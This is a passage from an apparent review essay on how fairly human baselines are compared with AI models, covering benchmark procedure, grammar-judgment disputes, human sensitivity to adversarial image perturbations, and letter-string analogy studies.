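A model can misunderstand the instructions and still get every easy item right. For example, an instruction to choose the best summary could mean the most accurate or the best written. The difference doesn't matter when the wrong answers are about an unrelated topic, such as volcanoes. But if one wrong answer is an elegant sentence with a swapped name, the two meanings lead to different answers. Someone who has seen a practice item like this and learned the right answer knows which meaning the testers intend. Unclear instructions can therefore lower scores on hard items alone, and a model without practice items is more exposed to this problem.

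Giving models practice has changed the result of at least one comparison. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, and the models none. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had seen.

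Screening also raises human scores. Dentella and colleagues tested 80 people on grammar, after excluding 14 others who got at least one attention check wrong. One check asked about the scrambled sentence "Red is new door the". The exclusions were reasonable, since we learn little about human grammar from people who aren't reading, but they removed 15% of the original group, and no model could be excluded for a careless answer.

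Removing people who click at random should raise human scores on both easy and hard items. It would make the drop in human scores from easy to hard items look smaller only if it also removed attentive people who find the hard items difficult, which could happen if the qualification test resembles those items.

People can also affect whose results are counted by dropping out. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is a study of puzzles in which people work out a rule from examples and then draw the resulting grid of coloured squares. On the harder of two sets, 242 of 946 participants did not finish. The average score was 64.2%, but it would have been 55.9% if those who dropped out had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

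### The order of the options

A preference for one position can also lower accuracy mainly on hard items. Suppose a model has a *d′* of 6 on easy two-option items and 1.5 on hard ones, where *d′* is the measure of ability introduced earlier. Without a preference for either position, it would score about 100% and 86%. If it always adds a bonus of one standard deviation of its impressions to the first option, its answers on easy items almost never change. On hard items, accuracy rises to 96% when the right answer comes first and falls to 64% when it comes second. The average is 80%, six points lower than without the preference, although the model can tell the options apart just as well.

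Order effects do not fully explain every low score, however. In CompoSET, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct image much more often when it came first. By the same calculation, a model with the same *d′* and no such preference would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so this preference hid very little ability.

### Time and rereading

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much rereading helps people. They used short statements about who had kissed, hugged or avoided whom, each followed by a question. An earlier study had reported that people answered 90% of these questions correctly and beat every model tested.

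Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to 120 people. Half saw the statements and the question together and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared and scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored between the two groups, so it beat people only when they couldn't look back at the statements. The newer reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly.

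The team thinks the version without rereading is a better test of natural comprehension. For hard negatives, though, letting people reread seems fairer, because a model can refer back to the whole article while comparing summaries. People who can't reread have to remember whether Maria Dent or Paul Reyes made the argument, so the test also measures their memory.

Rakshit and colleagues found a human baseline of 85.2%, compared with 90% in the earlier study. They attribute the difference to very easy attention checks, which made up 5% of the earlier trials and counted towards the score. But adding that many correct answers to a score of 85.2% would raise it only to 85.9%, so most of the difference must have another cause, such as a different group of participants.

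People also spend longer on harder problems if they can. In LeGris and colleagues' study, which had no time limit for individual puzzles, people averaged 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the easier set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one. A language model that must answer at once does about the same amount of computation for easy and hard options of equal length. Letting it write out its reasoning first gives it something like the extra time people take.

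Even with unlimited time, people can be at a disadvantage. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, tire over many trials. If the hard items come last, fatigue could make hard wrong answers seem to hurt people more than they do.

### One answer against a vote

Researchers often combine several people's answers but take a single answer from a model. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least two out of three are right is

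*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.85, this is 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939, so people who are right 85% of the time reach 94% by voting. Voting helps less when people are already nearly perfect, so it shrinks the apparent loss from easy to hard items:

| Who answers | Easy items | Hard items | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
| Majority of three | 99.9% | 94% | 6 points |
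| Majority of five | Nearly 100% | 97% | 3 points |

A model with the same ability as one of these people would lose 13 points and appear more fragile than the group, so the asymmetry would be an artefact of the benchmark.

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If everybody got the same 15% of hard items wrong, the majority answer would still score 85%. Real groups probably fall between these two cases, because some wrong options mislead many people and others mislead only careless readers.

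In the 2023 summary experiment, the human scores came from majority votes of three screened workers, while GPT-4 answered each item once. A voted score of 90% would require individuals to be right only about 80% of the time, so the claim that people stayed accurate on hard negatives is weaker for individuals than for groups. But that difference of about ten points is small compared with GPT-4's fall from 100% to 19%, so voting cannot explain most of the gap. Taking a vote among several of GPT-4's own answers would probably not have helped it much either, because voting strengthens whatever preference a test-taker has, and GPT-4 leaned towards wrong options.

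Using a majority vote as the human score matters more when the gap between people and models is small. In *SAGE*, the picture-choosing test described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol trailed the majority of three annotators by 14 points on verbs and 19 on names. If the annotators' errors were independent, the majority's scores imply that one person would be right about 78% of the time on verbs and 84% on names. The model could therefore trail one person by as little as 4 points on verbs and 10 on names.

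Crediting people with every problem that anyone solved inflates the baseline even more. LeGris and colleagues found that for 98.8% of the harder puzzles, at least one person reached the solution within three attempts. The average person solved 64.2% within three attempts and 47.8% on the first. The 98.8% shows that nearly all the puzzles are solvable, but it does not describe how well any one person did.

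### A dispute about grammar

One disagreement shows how a change of procedure can reverse a conclusion. Dentella and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, davinci2, davinci3 and ChatGPT, on 80 sentences, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight features of English grammar. They asked whether each sentence was grammatically correct, and repeated every question ten times. The models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models answered "yes" to three-quarters of the questions, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and much better on the ungrammatical ones.

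The team attributed people's mistakes to fatigue, distraction and slips of the finger, but took the models' mistakes as evidence that the models had not learned the rules. They considered whether the models had misunderstood the task, and noted that no error warnings had appeared. The lack of warnings is weak evidence that the models understood the task, because a model that misreads a question will usually answer it wrongly without triggering a warning.

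Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the models in two ways. They first paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Each pair was in effect a two-option question with a hard wrong answer. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for sentences with nested clauses. People had also done poorly on those, with 47.1% correct.

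They then repeated the original questions with the instructions that people had received, which were to press C for correct or N for not correct. The models had originally answered freely. With the new instructions, the bias towards "yes" disappeared for every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. The instructions may not account for all of the improvement, because Dentella's team had not tested GPT-4 and the sentences were already public before this retest.

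Some of the human "mistakes" also looked like differences in usage. One group of participants accepted every sentence in which "themselves" referred to a single person, while another rejected those the answer key marked as wrong. And 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key also marked as wrong.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, called this a double standard, because people had judged single sentences while the models' probabilities came from pairs. They looked for a probability cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but even the best one was right only about 60% of the time.

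In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why a probability cut-off should work badly even for a model that has learned the grammar. A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning, so a grammatical sentence about something unusual can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something common. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning removes most of that difference. The researchers predicted that probability would separate unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly, and that models' and people's preferences within pairs would be correlated. They confirmed both predictions on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese.

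The pairs are therefore good evidence that davinci2 and davinci3 were sensitive to grammar. The direct questions show that these models could not reliably report what they were sensitive to, whereas people mostly could. That failure still counts against the models if knowing a language includes being able to make such reports. But their low scores on the direct questions are poor evidence that they could not tell a correct sentence from a nearly correct one.

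### Standards for human baselines

For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to rate the answer options for 30 items from each of nine published tests, most of them about social situations, morality or humour. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where chance was 50%. People rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of choosing one, so these figures are not ordinary test scores, but they still show that an answer key can be a poor guide to what people think.

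The team makes five recommendations:

- Collect answers from an adequate number of real people, and use those answers as the standard.
- Compare models with the whole spread of human answers, because a majority vote discards disagreement.
- Let each person express degrees of belief and uncertainty.
- Start from a theory of the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
- Use rich, realistic tasks, including ones on which people disagree.

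Ying and colleagues intend this advice for tests of whether models resemble people, and say it may not suit tests of skill. A comparison of easy and hard negatives is partly a test of resemblance and partly a test of skill. It needs the full spread of human answers, because an average can hide a few items that nearly everyone gets wrong. But it also needs items with one defensible answer, so answers to disputed items should not count as errors for people or models.

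*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It can help readers judge a human baseline because developers who follow it should state how many people took part, how they recruited them and what resources the participants had. Developers should also explain why if they summarise human scores differently from the model's, for example by comparing a vote with a single answer.

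### A fair comparison of easy and hard items

A fair test of the asymmetry could follow these steps:

1. Write an easy and a hard version of each item, with the same source, question and right answer. Choose the wrong options without looking at how people or models respond, and have independent checkers confirm that they are wrong.
2. Show each person only one version of an item, chosen at random, and mix easy and hard items together. Give the model each item in a fresh conversation.
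3. Give people and models the same instructions and the same practice items with answers, including at least one hard negative.
4. Let people reread and take their time, and let models reason before they answer. Record how much time or computation each uses.
5. Vary the order of the options for everyone, and report accuracy separately for each position.
6. Decide in advance whom to exclude, using questions that are not part of the test. Publish the results with and without those people.
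7. Score individual people against individual model answers. If people vote, let several answers from the same model vote too.
8. Compare the model's loss from easy to hard items with the average person's loss, both in accuracy and in *d′*, and report the uncertainty of the difference. Make the easy items difficult enough that neither side scores 100%.

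## Small changes to images: how far people are immune

Even a test that met all of these conditions could not treat people and models alike if it used altered photographs. Researchers can search for the change that most misleads a network, but they cannot do this for a brain, so they show people images designed to mislead networks. In these indirect tests, people resist small changes far better than ordinary networks do, though not completely.

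### How a program finds the change

To make an adversarial example, a program looks for the change that most raises a classifier's error, among all changes up to a set size:

δ\* = arg max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- *x* is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and *y* is its correct label.
- *f* is the classifier, which gives each category a probability.
- *L* is the loss, a measure of error. It is usually −log of the probability that *f* gives to *y*, so it is near zero when the classifier is confident and right.
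- δ is the list of changes, ‖δ‖ is their size, and ε is the limit on that size.
- "arg max" means the δ that makes the loss largest.

To force a particular wrong label *t*, as in the search described earlier, the program instead minimizes *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*). In both cases, if the total change exceeds the limit after a step, the program trims it back to the limit.

Researchers measure the size of the change in two ways. One is the largest change to any single pixel value. The other is the overall distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), which can stay small even when a few pixels change a lot, if the rest hardly change.

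In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to ordinary photographs could make standard networks misclassify them. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of a photograph of bananas. Changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range made a standard network label the bananas a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the pattern of changes.

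For several years, most researchers assumed that people were immune to such changes, but hardly anyone had checked. Some of the famous examples could not have shown whether people were immune. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the pattern that made a model label a panda as a "gibbon" was smaller than one brightness step in a standard image file, so such a file could not store it.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

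Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test in 2018. Changes that fool several networks often fool others too, so the team searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once. They also gave each network an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the human eye does. The changes were large enough to notice, shifting pixels by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels.

Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Because the display was so short, people labelled even unaltered photographs correctly only about 75% of the time. Near-perfect scores could have hidden an effect of the alterations.

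A pattern might lower accuracy just by making the image messier. As a control, the team added each pattern to the photograph upside down, which kept the amount of clutter the same. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones misled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

People also did worse with the upright patterns. Each person gave one result for each pair of labels they worked on, and 61 of these 91 results were less accurate with upright patterns than with flipped ones. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

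In another condition, both labels were wrong. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the team had altered the image towards "dog". They chose the intended label more than half the time for all three pairs. Clutter alone cannot explain that, since it would not favour either label.

Elsayed and colleagues found that people generally weren't fooled when they could look as long as they liked. A later check suggests a small effect remains. When 50 people sorted cats from dogs without a time limit, they were wrong on 13.5% of images with upright patterns and 8.9% of those with flipped patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that the upright patterns may have covered details that distinguish cats from dogs.

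### Small biases without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided both large changes and short displays by showing people two nearly identical copies of a photograph and letting them take their time. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette. The team had altered one copy to push networks towards the label "cat" and the other to push them towards "truck". They sometimes asked people which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck.

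The 389 participants' answers tended to match the networks'. Averaged over changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, people chose the expected copy 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The expected copy depended on the question, so they could not have done this by always picking the sharper or less distorted one. Two similar experiments, with about 390 people each, also found small biases.

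Even with changes of only two levels, people showed a detectable bias, choosing the expected copy 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the patterns chose it 85.3% of the time. Inattention explains little of the difference. Even if people had guessed on half of the trials, they would have chosen the expected copy on only 54% of the others. Measured by *d′*, the network's response to the patterns was about 20 times as strong as people's.

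This comparison is unusually fair because the team designed the patterns for neither that particular network nor the participants. It supports the claim that the network is much more sensitive than people, but not that people are completely immune. It also does not show that people mistook an omelette for a cat. Other participants made few errors when they classified single altered images, even with changes of 16 levels.

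### Guessing what a machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. They ran eight experiments with five sets of images, and recruited 200 people for most experiments. The first used 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. For example, it had labelled a golden blob a "bagel". People chose between the network's label and one taken at random from another image, and picked the network's 74% of the time, where chance was 50%.

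People might have succeeded merely because bagels are golden and pinwheels are not. The second experiment therefore asked people to pick between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People tended to prefer the first choice on 71% of the images, compared with 94% when the alternative was a random label. In later experiments, people could often work out the label a network had given to an altered handwritten digit, or to a photograph with a small patch of noise in the corner.

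In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It depended on which images the experimenters chose and which labels they offered. When the team controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Much of the original result may therefore reflect educated guesses from colour and other superficial features.

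Guessing a network's answer is also different from being fooled by the image. Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction when they note that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one. They doubt that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but suggest that the limits of the eye may be responsible, in which case the failure would be one of performance rather than competence.

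Averaging many adversarial patterns, the small changes that fool networks, can reveal some of what networks respond to. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues used 270 networks to generate patterns for 200 photographs, then averaged the patterns for each photograph. A pattern from one network looked like noise, but the average often showed the outline of the original object with light and dark reversed. Adding that average to the photograph would partly cancel the object out.

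Participants who saw only the magnified average patterns chose the right category from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. At equal strength, the average patterns also cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while patterns from a single network cut it to 63.3%. The weaknesses that networks share therefore partly involve shapes that people can recognise, although nobody tested whether the altered photographs fooled people.

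### Patterns from networks that resist attack

Developers can make a network more resistant through adversarial training, in which they alter its training images to fool it and teach it to give the correct labels anyway. The resulting network, called a robust network, largely ignores faint patterns. A program has to change sturdier features to mislead it, and people seem to use some of those features too.

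Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. The team had altered the photographs using either an ordinary network or a robust one. They kept each altered photograph within a distance of 30 from the original, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130 and the maximum is 388. Random noise of that size did not affect people's answers.

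Patterns from the ordinary network also had almost no effect. With patterns from the robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the intended animal, while staying within the same distance of the original image, did not work. With photographs from the internet and social media, people still chose the category the team aimed for 55% of the time.

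These effects are far larger than those in the earlier studies. In follow-up tests of the first kind of pattern, which only had to disrupt the original category, the effect was about the same whether people saw the image for 100 or 800 milliseconds. People were still more resistant than the robust networks. Disrupting people's answers as often as a second robust network's took a change about twice as large.

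It is less clear that people were making mistakes, because Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's label as an error. If the altered image contains a convincing dog, "dog" is a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using changes that didn't alter the category people saw when they had unlimited time. The 2023 result from Gaziv and colleagues shows that a moderate change can transform what people see, but not that people misread an image that still shows the original object.

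### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos think it very unlikely that people have adversarial examples in the strict sense. By their definition, a tiny change must be able to get any image classified as any chosen category. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of 1% or less per pixel value could make people classify an image of bananas as a crocodile. They reason that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that tiny changes cannot alter an object's outline much.

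They distinguish such images from hard photographs, ambiguous pictures and optical illusions. People make errors on all of these, but an illusion depends on a particular arrangement, whereas an attack on a network can start from almost any photograph. They also object that Elsayed and colleagues used only pairs of similar categories, and viewing conditions in which people often made mistakes anyway.

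Wichmann and Geirhos published their conjecture in May 2023, before the two larger studies appeared that August. Neither study refutes it:

| Study | Size of change, as a share of the pixel range | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 12.5% | 63 or 71 ms | Errors rose by 4 to 9 points |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | 0.8% | Unlimited | Expected choice 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
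| Gaziv and colleagues, aiming for one category | 7.7%, if spread evenly | 200 ms | Intended category 60% of the time (chance 11%) |

If each pixel value could change by at most 1%, the overall distance between the original and changed images would be at most 3.9, about an eighth of what Gaziv and colleagues used. The smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues tested is within this limit. It slightly affected which of two copies of a photograph people chose, but it did not change what they thought the photograph showed.

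Wichmann and Geirhos say they would change their minds if people looked directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, chose between "banana" and "crocodile", and answered "crocodile". One convincing success would refute the conjecture. Failures can only make it more plausible, because every pattern so far was found by searching on networks, and such a search could miss a pattern that fools people.

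### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

If small changes can transform what people see, some attacked images in standard tests may have the wrong labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found many such cases in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. They trained a network to resist such attacks, and it correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This was the record in 2024, about three percentage points above the previous one. The network correctly classified 93.68% of the unaltered images.

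Three people then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong, and were right on about 64%. The team assumed that these people would have been right on all the other attacked images, and so estimated human accuracy at 90.46%. The three did considerably better on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attack caused most of their errors.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed what the label said. An image counted as valid if one person had labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four raters, one of which was GPT-4, had labelled it correctly. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category. In one example, an attack changed a photograph labelled "horse" so much that people no longer saw a horse.

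Invalid images help explain why people scored below 100%, but not why the network scored lower than people. When the team removed these images, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate rose to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

The human estimate is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and if they would have misclassified 5% of the 7,371 images they never saw, the estimate would drop from 90% to about 87%. The comparison also favoured people because the attack targeted the network and not the raters, just as a test made of questions that one model got wrong is biased against that model. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not show how people would perform if attacked directly.

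### Images on which models disagree

Patterns that mislead robust networks also affect people, so these networks might sort images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four robust classifiers. The classifiers correctly labelled 71% to 80% of ordinary photographs, and 42% to 62% after an attack that changed pixel values by up to 4 of 255 levels.

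Instead of altering photographs, the team used an image generator to make controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree. For each image, they picked two classifiers and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car". A program adjusted the generator's settings to minimise

−log *f*₁(*A* | *x*) − log *f*₂(*B* | *x*)

where *f*₁(*A* | *x*) is the probability that the first classifier gives to category *A* for image *x*, and *f*₂(*B* | *x*) is the probability that the second gives to category *B*. The sum is small only if each classifier is confident in its own category. The team made 1,008 such images from six pairs of classifiers and eight categories.

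Sixty people each sorted 168 images into the two categories with no time limit, and ten people saw each image. They mostly agreed. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each classifier, tested on the images made with it, predicted people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. This was true even for images on which all ten people agreed.

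Those four scores had to average 50%, however bad that looks for the classifiers. The two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, and people could choose only between their two answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. In the most uneven pair, people sided with one classifier 57.9% of the time and with the other 42.1%. Even if all four classifiers had agreed with people on 99% of ordinary images, the program could still have searched for images on which two of them disagreed, and the average would still have been 50%.

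Reznik and colleagues reply that the design did not force each classifier to score 50%. When they simulated people whose judgements followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The simulation is correct, but the other three classifiers would then have averaged about 38%. The near-equal scores in the actual experiment therefore show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but not how close the four were as a group.

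A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that the team did not use to make or choose the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 points (uncertainty range 12 to 16). Because chance is 50%, the classifiers' agreement with people was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement with each other. The original four did about as well on images made with other pairs, at 64.6% to 72.0%, so being the target had lowered their agreement by roughly 18 points.

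The 17 classifiers had similar designs and training to the original four, so they may share some weaknesses that the search exploited. However, they agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, which suggests that they were not all making the same mistakes. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's vision may also have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can target an individual brain. This is another reason why it is fairer to compare people with classifiers that nobody had targeted.

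The 14-point gap is good evidence that robust classifiers and people draw the boundaries between categories differently, which is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that the two share some sensitivities. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when an ordinary photograph is changed slightly, but it has little effect on how the network classifies images far from any photograph. Among the 17 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often. All of these models only sort images into fixed categories, so the result may not extend to models that can reason about a picture.

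### Patterns that carry real information

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of the patterns behind adversarial examples are useful cues that people do not notice, rather than flaws in the network unrelated to its task. In their terms, a feature is any number *f*(*x*) that a program can calculate from an image *x*. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that the sign of *f*(*x*) tends to match the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Features that are useful but not robust help a classifier with ordinary photographs but leave it open to attack.

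To test whether such features are enough to classify images, the team did the following:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked another category, such as "cat".
2. They made a small change that led a standard classifier to label the photograph "cat". To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They gave the altered photograph the label "cat" and repeated the process for the whole training set, so that the labels looked wrong to people.
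4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the patterns were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In fact, it did far better than chance, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad categories:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine categories |
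|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new category picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new category fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 11% |

In the third row, all dogs might get the label "cat", so visible features were consistently paired with the wrong label. A classifier that learned only what people can see would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. When the new category was random, a little of the accuracy could have come from visible features, because the changes may have altered those slightly too.

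The explanation also accounts for why one pattern often fools many networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on altered images from the third version. The original patterns most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. The team also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust classifier.

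Some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, built examples of this kind, which teach a new classifier nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint cues are in general, reasoning that if they were as good as visible ones, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose descriptions of images from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues' narrower result is that some patterns people overlook are reliable evidence for sorting these photographs into these categories. A network that follows those patterns is therefore not responding to noise, though this leaves open what the network understands.

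## Reworded and unfamiliar problems: whether people stay accurate

Faint patterns in a photograph don't change its meaning for people, but a hard negative changes what a sentence means. Premise 1, that people are about as accurate on hard items as on easy ones, therefore needs evidence from reading and reasoning. That evidence is mixed. People mostly stayed accurate on puzzles with an unfamiliar alphabet, while GPT models failed. But changing a single word in questions about everyday events misled both people and models.

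### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

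Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in its training data, so they wrote new ones with a shuffled alphabet, shown here in groups of five letters:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that w comes straight after k, and q straight after r. If x y l k changes to x y l w, what should t n j r change to? The rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one, so the answer is t n j q. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would write t n j s. A harder version replaces the last letter with the one two places later, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a.

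Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, gave such puzzles to 121 students and to GPT-3. (Jevin West is not the Peter West who led the 2023 summary experiment.) Each student attempted 18 puzzles: six ordinary ones, six with two-step intervals, and six with both two-step intervals and the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three sets. On the last set, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six puzzle types. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order, which don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

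Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same across all the alphabets, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over every alphabet, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

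People saw a worked example before the test, but that does not seem to explain the gap between them and the models. When Lewis and Mitchell gave the models similar instructions with an example, the models did worse than with the shorter prompt used in the main test.

However, people were both accurate and consistent across alphabets only on puzzles they found manageable. Some puzzles also required applying the rule to a different kind of string, such as one with doubled letters or in reverse order. With one such complication, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%, and people did substantially worse with symbols than with letters. With three, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%, and neither score changed much between alphabets.

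Lewis and Mitchell found a sharper contrast with digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one entry missing. In a simple case the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 with a blank, and the answer is 6. The original puzzles always had the blank at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, or replaced the digits with symbols, and gave each of 301 people only one version:

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
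|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models began ahead of people but lost about 33 points when the blank moved, while people lost nothing. Nobody scored near 100% on the original puzzles, so a ceiling effect cannot have hidden a loss by people. GPT-4 could also read the new format well enough to locate the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid. One plausible cause of the models' loss is that language models are trained to continue text from left to right, and solving a puzzle with the blank at the end means doing just that. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they had little chance to approach the grid in another way.

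### Whether the letter puzzles test counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet adds a demand unrelated to analogy. They argue that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, which takes precise counting, and language models are known to count badly.

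They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles on its own, and did about as well as people when it used code. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering also helped, but much less.

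GPT-4 used the code to turn letters into numbers, though nobody had told it to. In the worked example, x y l k → x y l w becomes 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, and t n j r becomes 9 10 11 12, so the answer is 9 10 11 13, or t n j q. In a preprint of the same paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describe ten puzzles in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a two-step interval. It got nine wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the interval.

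Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles do not require counting. A solver only needs to know that q comes after r in the altered alphabet, not that r is the twelfth letter. They had checked that the models could do this. When asked for the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time. They also objected that arithmetic on letter positions defeats the purpose of the puzzles, whose inventors meant them to test general ideas such as "next" and "previous".

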